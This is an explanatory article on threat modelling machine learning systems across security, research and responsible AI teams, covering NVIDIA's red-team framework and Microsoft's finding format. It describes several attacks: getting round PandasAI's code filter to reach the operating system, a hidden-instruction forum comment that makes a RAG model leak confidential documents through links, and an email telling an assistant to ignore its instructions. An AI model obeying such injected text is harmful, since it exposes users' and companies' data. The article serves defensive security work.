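# Threat modelling of machine learning systems across teams: dividing assessment work under one framework

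## What a threat model is and who assesses machine learning systems

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what its owners do about each threat. Microsoft engineers were writing threat models for ordinary software by about 1999. Security staff now also write them for machine learning systems, such as image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents, which get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

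Machine learning systems fail in some ways that ordinary software does not, and in a large company several groups look for these failures. A security red team attacks the system as an outsider would. Defenders monitor it in use. Machine learning researchers study the model itself, responsible AI staff look for harm to people, and outside evaluators may test the product before or after release. Each group tends to keep its own list of problems in its own vocabulary, so they can all miss a weakness that shows only when two lists are compared. The usual remedy is a shared threat model, which all the teams consult and update with their results. Teams often disagree about what "threat model" means, however, and they have to settle that before they can share one.

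### Four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant and former Microsoft engineer, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of each question, arguing that people who rephrase them usually lose something.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams normally answer it with a simple picture, often a data flow diagram, with shapes for the parts of the system and arrows for the data moving between them. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it invites an analysis of the whole product, including parts that have become hard to change. An earlier version used "you" instead of "we", which sounded like a consultant talking. Using "we" also makes each team state its own perspective. If one team builds a mobile app and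 another builds the servers behind it, each knows best how to handle the threats to its own part.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad. Executives and engineers worry about the same events but describe them differently, and a plain question keeps them from arguing over what counts as a threat.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways: mitigate the risk with a control, eliminate it by removing the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack does not count the repair work itself as threat modelling, because teams that include it come to see threat modelling as slow and heavy.

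The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats and filed tickets. Shostack now reads it more broadly and over a longer period, asking for instance whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports reveal fewer or less severe problems than before. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* instead phrases the question as whether the job was "good enough". Shostack grants that this suits beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from the long-term view.

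### Husky AI, a small worked case

In 2020 the security researcher Johann Rehberger built Husky AI, a web service that guesses whether a picture shows a husky, so that he could attack it. He published its threat model in Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*. Husky AI is very simple and predates the chatbot boom, which makes it a good example for learning the vocabulary of threat modelling.

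Its *assets*, the things worth protecting, are the training and validation images, the public web interface, the stored model file, the notebook that holds the training code, a key for Bing's image search, and the SSH keys for remote login.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Husky AI has one at the web interface, where strangers upload pictures, another where training images arrive from the internet, and a third at the remote login.

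An *attack path* is the sequence of steps from an attacker's entry to a harm. For example, an attacker might steal an engineer's SSH key, log in to the machine that holds the model, and replace the model file with a retrained copy that labels certain chosen pictures as huskies. If the system does not log changes to that file, the attacker can also deny having touched it. Rehberger's list includes all these steps, but in three separate entries under three different assets. Because a list sorted by asset does not show the path, someone has to draw it.

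*Residual risk* is what remains after the mitigations, and someone must accept it. A risk that looks harmless on its own can make another risk worse. Rehberger accepted the risk that an attacker reads the model file, which was reasonable because he would have published the model himself if it had not exceeded GitHub's upload limit. But he also noted that a stolen copy would help an attacker make fake husky pictures, and he had no defence in place against those.

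Microsoft's free threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats from Rehberger's diagram. Many were repetitive, and he reports that engineers commonly complain about the noise. His published appendix holds 19 entries, and he picked nine threats to build attacks for. Each entry has a category, a description, the state of the defence and a line headed "Red Team Opportunity". Five of them, abridged:

| Threat | State of the defence | Red team test |
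|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters training images on their way in | Mitigated by an encrypted connection | Check that the code really verifies the server's certificate |
| A malformed image triggers a memory error | No explicit defence; isolation not yet built | Feed in garbled images and look for crashes |
| Attacker reads the model file | Accepted risk | Break into the experimentation environment and download it |
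| Attacker obtains pictures that users uploaded | Considered mitigated; pictures stay in memory only briefly | Get in and look for copies in temporary folders |
| Attacker changes the model file and denies it | Weak | Retrain the model or plant a backdoor |

Fifteen of the 19 entries propose a test, including several that Rehberger had marked as mitigated. This is the list's most useful feature, because a red team can use the tests to check whether the mitigations work. For two threats that involved destroying or corrupting image files, he suggested a table-top exercise, in which people talk through an attack without carrying it out.

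The entries have no fields for an owner or a test result. Rehberger hardly needed them because he built, defended and attacked the system himself. A *threat register*, the list form of a shared threat model, adds both fields, which a company with six teams needs.

### The narrower sense in machine learning papers

Machine learning papers on attacks also have a passage headed "threat model", but they use the term more narrowly, to mean what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. *Attacker model* is a clearer name for this.

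In research on image classifiers the attacker model often fits in one line. The attacker takes an image x with the correct label y and looks for an altered image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f is the classifier and ε is a small number. With p = ∞, the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The paper then reports how often the classifier survives. Such a strict rule lets researchers compare one defence with another, and it has taught them a good deal about how models work.

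It describes real attackers poorly. Hamon and Junklewitz (2022), in *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test*, point out that real attackers try to keep their costs down, so an attack of this kind matters in practice only where nothing simpler would achieve the same result. The two researchers, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that security experts often find the research literature too academic, while researchers without a security background struggle to relate to the literature on security practice. Their short position paper does not measure any of this, but the confusion between the two groups is easy to understand.

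A research team might tell the Husky AI product team that a new model is "robust under our threat model", meaning that pixel changes smaller than ε rarely fool it. The product team, for whom a threat model covers the whole service, might then conclude that the service is safe and close the entry on misclassification. But visitors to the website aren't limited to pixel changes smaller than ε. They can upload wolves, cartoons or thousands of random pictures until one passes, and this kind of brute force is the first attack on Rehberger's list.

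A researcher can also misread a security engineer's threat model. The engineer may write that model theft is "in the threat model and mitigated" because few people can open the model file. The researcher knows that an attacker can copy a model by sending it questions and recording the answers, and wants to know how many questions a user may send and whether the service returns probabilities or just a label. The engineer's threat model may cover neither point. Both use the term correctly, but the engineer means a list of threats and mitigations, while the researcher means a description of the attacker. Teams can avoid this confusion by including the attacker model in each entry of the threat model, so that any threat marked "mitigated" is tied to a specific attacker.

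The word "threat" is ambiguous. Some security communities use it for the attacker rather than the harmful event, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes. People who talk of threat modelling machine learning may also mean either threats *to* the system, such as theft of the model, or threats *from* it, such as a chatbot that writes phishing emails. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* draws the two side by side for this reason.

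### The main classes of attack

Seven names recur in every discussion of the subject.

- **Evasion**: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, for example by changing a few pixels in a picture.
- **Poisoning**: the attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something false, or learns a hidden trigger (a backdoor).
- **Model extraction**: the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to build a copy.
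- **Model inversion**: the attacker works back from a model's outputs to what its training data looked like, such as a person's face.
- **Membership inference**: the attacker finds out whether one particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a clinic's patients, the bare fact of membership is a leak.
- **Direct prompt injection**: a user types instructions that make a language model disregard the ones its developer gave it.
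- **Indirect prompt injection**: the attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The user may be the victim here, unaware of the hidden text, as MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* notes.

Prompt injection can give an attacker a foothold for further steps, according to MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*. This distinguishes it from the older classes of attack. If a model only produces text, the damage is mostly limited to bad text, but an agent that can send mail or run code could let the attacker do those things too.

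The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the standard taxonomy of these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the last finished edition. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A team still has to work out which attacks matter for its own product.

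### STRIDE, ATT&CK and ATLAS

Teams usually start from an existing list of threats when they ask "What can go wrong?" STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Rehberger tried to find at least one threat of each kind for every asset. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani matched each kind to the security property it violates, then redefined those properties for machine learning.

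| STRIDE threat | Ordinary meaning | Property at stake | The property for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone takes on another's identity | Authenticity | The output verifiably comes from the model |
| Tampering | An attacker changes data | Integrity | No unauthorised party can alter or add information during the model's life cycle |
| Repudiation | Someone erases the record of an action in order to deny it | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
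| Information disclosure | Sensitive information leaks | Confidentiality | Use of the model exposes only its input and output |
| Denial of service | An attacker exhausts resources | Availability | The model returns useful outputs, clearly different from noise |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains higher rights | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

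Mauri and Damiani define the confidentiality row more precisely. Let F be a model trained on data that includes an example e, and let F′ be a model trained on the same data with e replaced by a random example. F is confidential if observing it in use reveals no more about e than observing F′ would. Membership inference succeeds when F does not meet this condition.

Evasion fits STRIDE's categories badly because the attacker sends a permitted input through a permitted channel and breaks no access rule. Rehberger classifies it as spoofing in his main text but as tampering in his appendix. Under Mauri and Damiani's definitions, one could also argue that it is denial of service, since a fooled model has not returned a useful output. STRIDE works well for reminding assessors of possible threats, but it is less reliable for classifying findings across several teams, because two teams can put the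 same finding in different categories.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, publishes catalogues based on what attackers do. One of them, ATT&CK, covers attacks on conventional computer systems. It describes them in terms of *tactics* (the attacker's purpose at one stage, such as first getting in), *techniques* (the method used) and *procedures* (the exact steps of a particular attack), which security people shorten to TTPs. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the part on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques as of October.

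ATLAS is the counterpart of ATT&CK for AI systems. It draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (MITRE, 2023), so criminals have not necessarily used every technique it lists. The current data file of MITRE ATLAS (2026) defines 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from using a public interface to full knowledge of a model's internals, and AI Attack Staging, which is the preparation of an attack on a particular model. Staging includes training a stand-in model to practise on, and attackers can do some of it offline, where defenders cannot interfere.

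In August 2026, MITRE ATLAS had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under its tactics, according to a count that Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* credits to MITRE. Eleven months earlier, it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). New releases now come monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), so a threat register that uses ATLAS's labels needs regular updates. Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence, up to use in real attacks. A team with little time can start with the techniques that have the strongest evidence.

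According to 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, ATT&CK's October release added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, so security staff can now find the same attack in both catalogues. Neither catalogue is a threat model, because both describe what attackers do in general and not which assets matter to a particular company. Both also start from an adversary, so they offer little help with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith.

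### Who does the assessing

Job titles and the boundaries between roles vary between companies, but six functions recur. The people who perform them differ as much in what they can see as in their skills.

The **red team** emulates attackers, or ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. It is the group most likely to discover that several small weaknesses combine, as the stolen key and the unlogged model file did in Husky AI. However, it tests for a few weeks, within agreed limits, so its findings cover only the system as it was during the test.

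The **blue team** prevents, detects and responds to attacks. It has the logs and knows what normal traffic looks like, so if Husky AI receives a thousand near-identical pictures in an hour, the blue team can judge whether this is an attack or heavy normal use. It also knows whether the red team's break-in set off an alarm, which the red team often cannot tell. In *purple teaming*, the two teams work together, sharing techniques and results as they go.

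The **research team** studies weaknesses of models and develops attacks, measurements and defences. With access to a model's internals, the team can find out whether a failure is specific to one input or will recur in every model trained the same way. It can also judge whether a defence would survive an attacker who knows how it works. The team may know little about where the model fits into the product or what the model has permission to access.

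The **responsible AI team** defines and assesses harms to people, such as abuse, bias and dangerous advice. Most of these are threats from the system. If a loan model rejects one group of applicants too often, the security log shows nothing unusual, because every login was valid and every request was permitted. To find the problem, someone must first decide that this outcome counts as harm and then measure it.

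The **product team** builds and repairs the system. Its engineers know about shortcuts missing from the system diagram, data sources that will soon be connected, and what a proposed fix would break. Shostack notes that proposals from a threat model fit in with other work when a system is under active development, but look like random bugs when the product is in maintenance mode.

**Governance, risk and compliance** (GRC) sets an organisation's security requirements and tracks whether the teams meet them. It seldom finds a flaw itself, but it can compare systems. If ten product teams have each accepted the same small risk from the same supplier, GRC can see that these add up to a large risk. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how the risk registers of individual systems and departments feed a risk profile for the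 whole enterprise.

Outside evaluators are separate from all six. Shostack compares people who create a system with people who analyse it from outside, and finds that they differ in their access to information, their skills and the choices open to them. An outsider usually cannot redesign the product and may not get to see the diagram. However, an outsider did not build the product and has no release date to meet.

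People disagree about how far to merge these views. Shostack would like teams to collaborate on threats to the whole system, but warns that as diagrams grow, they become more removed from the people doing the work, and a smaller share of the analysis leads to action. The attack path through Husky AI is an argument for merging, because it crossed three assets and in a company might well have crossed three teams, none of which would have seen the whole path. Companies have tried to get the wide view without an unwieldy diagram. NVIDIA, for example, gives every kind of assessment a place in one framework, while Microsoft has its testers record findings in a common format.

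## NVIDIA: one framework in which every assessment has a place

The chip maker NVIDIA also develops AI models and software, and its AI red team tests them for weaknesses. In June 2023 NVIDIA published the framework that guides this team in *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, a blog post by Will Pearce and Joseph Lucas. The framework is a diagram with a place for every kind of assessment of a machine learning system, from a full red team operation to a routine vulnerability scan. Pearce and Lucas think it matters little exactly where each technology goes, as long as everything has a place. They wanted the diagram to give anyone with a stake in the work a quick overview of machine learning security, and they wanted to be able to add new attack techniques without redrawing it.

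### The layers

| Layer | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) | Technical, reputational and compliance risk |
| Assessment phases | Reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, harm and abuse |
| Development phases | Ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring, end-of-life |
| Technology stack | The tools and services that support each development phase |
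| Networks | The company's internal network and the internet |

GRC is at the top because its requirements apply to everything below. Technical risk is the chance that someone compromises a system through a flaw in it. Reputational risk covers model behaviour that reflects badly on the company, and compliance risk covers breaches of rules such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Pearce and Lucas compare the three risks to coloured lenses on one light, since the same event can look different through each. If an attacker exploits a flaw and copies customer records, the company has a technical failure, bad press and perhaps a legal duty to tell the customers.

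The development phases cover a model's life from the first meetings about it to its retirement. Pearce and Lucas define a machine learning system broadly to include the store of training data, the web server that hosts the model and any software that acts on the model's output. Each phase depends on the one before it, so damage in one phase can affect later ones. If someone plants mislabelled pictures while Husky AI is collecting its training data, the harm may appear only after deployment, when the service starts accepting pictures of wolves.

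An assessor can take one part of the diagram and fill in the detail. For example, a red team working on evasion can list the algorithms that work against a particular type of model and identify the servers they would affect.

### Which team takes which phase

Pearce and Lucas suggest that a company hand each assessment phase to a team with the right skills:

| Assessment phase | What it covers | Suitable team |
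|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finding out what is there, using techniques from ATT&CK or ATLAS | Offensive security |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary flaws in software and infrastructure | Offensive security |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | Machine learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Malicious use of a model, bias, and models that do not reflect the environment they work in | Responsible AI |

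Whichever team does the work, its results go back into the same framework. A company can therefore start with the teams it already has.

Pearce and Lucas acknowledge that many security specialists have little experience with harm and abuse. They included the topic in the framework so that technical staff would think about such harms during an assessment. Including it also gives ethics teams access to the security teams' tools and expertise.

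NVIDIA's red team prefers to have all these skills on the same team or on adjacent ones. Pearce and Lucas call the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable", noting that security staff had contributed to academic papers and data scientists had earned CVEs, the public identifiers for software flaws. This is decent evidence that people learned each other's skills. It doesn't show that a mixed team finds more flaws than separate teams that talk to each other, because Pearce and Lucas don't compare the two. A later proposal makes the general case for merging AI and cybersecurity red teams.

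The red team has kept its mix of skills. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) lists ten members, including Leon Derczynski, who is also a professor of natural language processing, according to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*.

### Model output that runs as code

Python's exec function runs text as a program. In one of Pearce and Lucas's examples, developers pass a language model's output straight to exec.

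Suppose a company has an assistant that draws charts. When an employee asks for a chart of last year's sales, the model writes a few lines of Python and the application runs them with exec to produce the chart. If an attacker words a chart request so that the model writes a command to copy files off the server, the application runs that too.

Pearce and Lucas place the problem under two assessment phases. The model follows malicious instructions, which is a model vulnerability, and the application runs the result unchecked, which is a technical vulnerability. The problem can also be placed in the framework's other layers. The weakness arises at deployment, when someone connects the model to exec. In the technology stack, it affects the application and its host machine, and the network layer covers what else that machine can reach. For GRC, it is a technical risk, and also a compliance risk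 if the files contain personal data.

Seeing both halves helps because the application is much easier to fix than the model. A researcher who tests only the model will report that it follows malicious instructions, which is true of language models in general and hard to change. The engineers who own the application can stop using exec, or run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

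NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a real case that the company's red team later found during a routine review of an internal analytics tool. The tool was built on PandasAI, a third-party library that turns plain-language questions into Python and filters the generated code for dangerous operations. The red team got round the filter by calling functions from untrusted libraries that the trusted ones had imported. With one prompt, it reached the operating system through pandas, a standard data analysis library.

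The repair took a long time:

- **April 2023**: an outside researcher publicly reports a first problem in the library.
- **June 2024**: NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers.
- **July 2024**: the maintainers release their first mitigations.
- **November 2024**: NVIDIA shows them that some ways round the filter still work.
- **February 2025**: CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, issues the identifier CVE-2024-12366.

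The maintainers added a language model that checks whether code is safe, but NVIDIA thinks it can be tricked in the same way. They also released an optional sandbox, and NVIDIA regards this kind of isolation as the only reliable fix. PandasAI has an obvious place in the framework's technology stack, but the framework makes no provision for the people outside the company who had to repair it.

In its practical security advice of October 2025, more than two years after Pearce and Lucas used the mistake as an example, NVIDIA still calls running exec on model output one of the most serious and recurring problems that its red team finds. The red team had by then assessed dozens of applications, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many had the flaw or how many teams fixed it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become rarer.

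### A model server that scans the network

Pearce and Lucas also offer seven scenarios for tabletop exercises. In one of them, someone is scanning the company's internal network from an inference server, a machine that runs a finished model and answers requests. They leave readers to place the scenario themselves. One way to do it is this:

1. **Assessment phase.** Scanning a network is reconnaissance. But the attacker must already control the server, so a technical vulnerability probably came first. If the model can run code, a prompt may have been the way in, and the case also belongs under model vulnerabilities.
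2. **Development phase.** The server belongs to deployment, and whoever noticed the scan was doing system monitoring. The assessors should also look at earlier phases, in case the server holds credentials for the training data or the model store.
3. **Technology stack.** The assessors list the software on the server and check it for known flaws.
4. **Networks.** Traffic is passing from the server to the rest of the internal network, so any barrier between them has failed or never existed.
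5. **GRC.** This is a technical risk, with compliance consequences if the server handles personal data.

Pearce and Lucas suggest questions to go with the scenarios, such as who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know if someone had changed one. A blue team could spot the scan, clean up the server and close the incident without realising that the attacker had also swapped the model file. The people who trained the model might be the only ones able to tell.

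The other scenarios are just as hard to put in one category. In one, a customer asks about personal data in a dataset that the company downloaded and has already used to train several models. This involves data collection, training and compliance, though there may have been no attack. In another, a model works badly in certain geographic regions, which may harm the people who live there or just be a sign of weak evaluation. In a third, someone sends a well-known dataset to the inference service, which might be an attempt to copy the model or a curious user running a benchmark.

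Pearce and Lucas admitted that their scenarios were "maybe a little contrived", but the one about the network scan no longer looks contrived. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports on six months of red-team attacks on AI agents. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. Where outgoing connections were strictly limited, the testers had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA had already called such limits mandatory in January 2026.

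### Boundaries and privilege tiers

Pearce and Lucas also use the development phases to decide where security controls should go. Their example is the pickle, a Python file format that data scientists often use to save models. Loading a pickle can run code that someone has hidden in it. A company could allow pickles during development, block them everywhere else, and require teams to convert each model to a safer format such as ONNX before it goes into production. Pearce and Lucas would rather see no pickles at all, but this policy, in effect a trust boundary around development, lets researchers use a convenient tool while keeping the risk out of sensitive environments.

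*Privilege tiering* means giving people and machines different rights in different phases or parts of the infrastructure. If the account used to collect training data can't access the deployed model, an attacker who steals that account can damage one phase but may not reach the rest of the pipeline. Pearce and Lucas apply the same idea between the technology stack, the company network and the internet.

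Machine learning tools often need this protection because their own access controls are weak. TensorBoard, which displays the progress of training, has no login. MLflow, which records experiments, has none by default, and people often start Jupyter notebook servers with the login switched off. Pearce and Lucas want teams to know that TensorBoard lacks a login and to set their network rules accordingly, but they don't insist that TensorBoard add one.

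Agents make boundaries harder to draw, because an agent may decide for itself where data goes next. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from February 2025, sorts systems into four levels by how predictable that is:

| Level | How the system works | What the threat modeller can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request goes to one model | Apply ordinary security for web interfaces |
| 1 | Several steps run in a fixed order | Trace the data by hand and keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools |
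| 2 | The model picks a path at fixed decision points | List all the paths and examine those that carry untrusted data |
| 3 | The model plans freely and can loop | Clean untrusted data on arrival and use taint tracing |

With *taint tracing*, the system marks a run as soon as untrusted data enters it, and from then on blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to approve their use. A level 3 system needs this because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

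NVIDIA found that most of the risk comes from an agent's tools, such as those that send email or make purchases, so a higher level of autonomy doesn't in itself mean more danger. Even an agent that plans freely can do little worse than misinform its user if it has no sensitive tools. A company can therefore save its most careful threat modelling for systems that combine high autonomy with sensitive tools.

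### What the framework leaves open

Pearce and Lucas acknowledge that their methodology "does not prescribe behaviors or processes" and only organises those that a company already has. It doesn't specify when teams should test, how they should write up a finding or how quickly they should fix it.

They also leave open who owns a problem that falls under several headings. With exec, the application's engineers could say that the model should refuse to write malicious code, and the researchers could reply that nobody should run a model's output unchecked. The diagram has a place for both views but no rule for settling the dispute, whereas a threat register would at least list an owner. Pearce and Lucas expect most of their scenarios to span several areas, so this gap would affect much of the work.

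NVIDIA also doesn't report any outcomes, such as the number of findings, repair times, or whether the framework helped teams avoid duplicate work. It taught a method based on the framework in a two-day course at the Black Hat security conference in 2023, but doesn't say whether the students' employers adopted it.

### How the division of work has changed

NVIDIA has since changed how it divides some of the work between teams. Its *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from February 2025, distinguishes two kinds of red teaming for language models, with definitions based partly on a study of people who do this work.

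Security red teaming covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability. It includes model extraction, adversarial inputs and inference of training data, which Pearce and Lucas had assigned to machine learning researchers. NVIDIA moved this work because using such findings and judging their impact typically takes a security background. Content red teaming looks for unwanted outputs, such as instructions for a crime or promises made in the company's name, and needs ethics or legal experts to judge the results.

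This division depends more on an attack's consequence than on its method. The same method might count as a security finding when it leaks a document and as a content finding when it produces an insult. That makes sense for judging impact, but two teams could easily record one underlying weakness twice.

NVIDIA also describes an "LLM red team" and an "AI red team" that both check its models and infrastructure, which fits the earlier preference for adjacent teams. Their results go into the company's model documentation, Model Card++, and inform its release decisions. If a model falls short, NVIDIA postpones the release.

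NVIDIA has also become clearer about who accepts a risk. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that scores each model from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and takes the highest score as the model's risk level. At levels 1 to 3, the engineering team documents its own results, with periodic reviews at level 3. Level 4 requires approval from the business unit's leader, and level 5 from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Separate risk management teams can intervene in development schedules and product launches.

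Individual hazards get a score as well:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result ranges from 1 to 64, and a high value for detectability or predictability means the hazard is hard to detect or predict. In Simkin and colleagues' sample entry, a user prompts a model to spread disinformation. The entry lists the asset, the hazard, three controls and the residual risk, which falls from 49 to 5. No combination of the published values gives 49 (the nearest is 48), so the numbers are probably illustrative. The sample resembles a threat register but has no column for an owner. The process specifies who approves a release but not who must repair a flaw that involves more than one team.

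### The AI Kill Chain

The 2023 diagram shows where a weakness belongs but not the order in which an attacker would use several weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, describes that order by adapting the Cyber Kill Chain, an older security model that breaks an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it.

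NVIDIA's example is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) application, which answers questions by looking up documents in a database and giving them to a language model. The database holds confidential documents but also collects comments from a public developer forum.

| Stage | What the attacker does | How to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Learns that the application reads forum comments and does not remove invisible characters | Restrict access, reveal less in error messages, watch for probing |
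| Poison | Posts a comment with hidden instructions, which the application copies into its database | Clean public data before storing it |
| Hijack | Waits until another user's question brings up the comment and the model obeys it, encoding the confidential documents in a link | Process trusted and untrusted documents in separate calls to the model |
| Persist | Does nothing more, as the comment stays in the database | Log which sources the model uses, so that staff can find and delete the comment |
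| Impact | Receives the documents when the victim's browser loads the link | Remove links from the output and block requests to unknown sites |

There is also a branch called iterate/pivot, for attackers who use one success to poison further data or rewrite an agent's goals. It doesn't apply to the example, because this application follows a fixed sequence of steps.

This is an attack path in the sense of the previous section, and blocking any one step can stop the attack or limit the damage. A company might have a data team clean forum comments, web developers handle the browser rules and the blue team handle the logs. NVIDIA lists the defences but doesn't assign them to anyone, so each company has to do that itself.

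The example is realistic, judging by the practical advice NVIDIA published three weeks later. The red team's top three findings were the exec problem, poor permissions on RAG databases, and applications that display links or images written by a model. The attacker in the Kill Chain example exploits the last two. Johann Rehberger, who built Husky AI, wrote in mid-2023 about stealing data through such links and images, and the red team was still finding the flaw in 2025.

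A team can also test one link of the chain at a time. Testers normally plant a malicious document and check whether the application's final answer changes. If it doesn't, they learn little, because the search may never have retrieved the document. When Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, they inserted malicious text directly into the search results and measured its effect at three later points to see which step stopped the attack or made it worse.

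They described each scenario in a standard form that gives the entry point, the points to observe, the attacker's goal and the measure of success. They ran 21 attacks five times each on all 22 scenarios, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. A form like this would work well in the "tests" field of a threat register, because another team could use it to rerun the test after a repair.

Ghosh and colleagues also bring two of the 2023 columns closer together by treating security as part of safety, on the grounds that a security failure in an agent often harms a person directly. If a hidden instruction makes an agent transfer a user's money, both the security team and the responsible AI team have reason to record the failure.

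NVIDIA's newer set of layers for agents, described in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026), separates the software that guides an agent's behaviour from the *runtime*, the environment that controls which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. The agent may propose an action, but the runtime controls whether it happens. The first common gap the article lists is unclear boundaries, where companies scatter their rules across prompts, models, agent software and infrastructure until it is hard to find the authoritative version. Even with a diagram that has a place for everything, someone still has to decide which rule takes precedence.

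### Which findings should get a CVE

Security teams often track flaws by their CVE identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, argues that this rarely makes sense for flaws in a model itself. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups:

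- **Flaws in the software around the model**, such as careless handling of user sessions. These deserve a CVE, but it belongs to the software.
- **Supply chain problems**, such as tampered model files. NVIDIA would track these with supply chain security measures.
- **Statistical behaviour of models**, such as memorising training data or misreading altered images. NVIDIA does not consider these vulnerabilities in the CVE sense, and would have application designers guard against them.

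NVIDIA bases this argument on a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the commands. NVIDIA argues that a model answering thousands of an attacker's questions is likewise working normally, and that the application should have limited the questions.

NVIDIA proposes two tests for any exception. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Deliberate poisoning can pass both tests. If someone trains a backdoor into a particular model file, users can check whether they have that file and replace it.

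The argument is strongest for weaknesses that all models share, since a CVE for a model's vulnerability to extraction would add no new information. It is weaker when one version of a model fails badly and the next does not, because users of the older version would benefit from a public warning. NVIDIA doesn't explain why a sharp difference between versions should count as mere statistical behaviour. It also publishes models itself, so it has an interest in who gets blamed.

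The PandasAI flaw has a CVE, which fits this policy because the library ran the code. Most findings under "model vulnerabilities" and "harm and abuse" would not get one. A company that tracks repairs by CVE number would miss those findings, so it needs its own record that lists biased models alongside unpatched servers.

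## Microsoft: one format for findings, with testing separated from repair

NVIDIA's framework shows where each assessment fits but does not specify how testers should write up their findings. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018, has published a format for this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "threat model ontology", a fixed set of parts for describing any attack or failure, whether the cause is a criminal, old software or a biased model.

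Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants). About three-quarters were software built around a model, so a format that covered only the model's own mistakes would have missed much of what could go wrong.

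### The parts of a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain the format with an assistant that summarises a user's emails:

| Part | What it records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the red team imitates | A scammer |
| TTPs | The stages, methods and exact steps of the attack | An email with hidden text tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link |
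| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell its developer's instructions from the contents of an email |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks, and the link steals data or installs malware |

This is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot worked the same way. The team takes the names of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS whenever it can.

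The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when an attacker has worked to get it, and they note that most safety research assumes an attacker.

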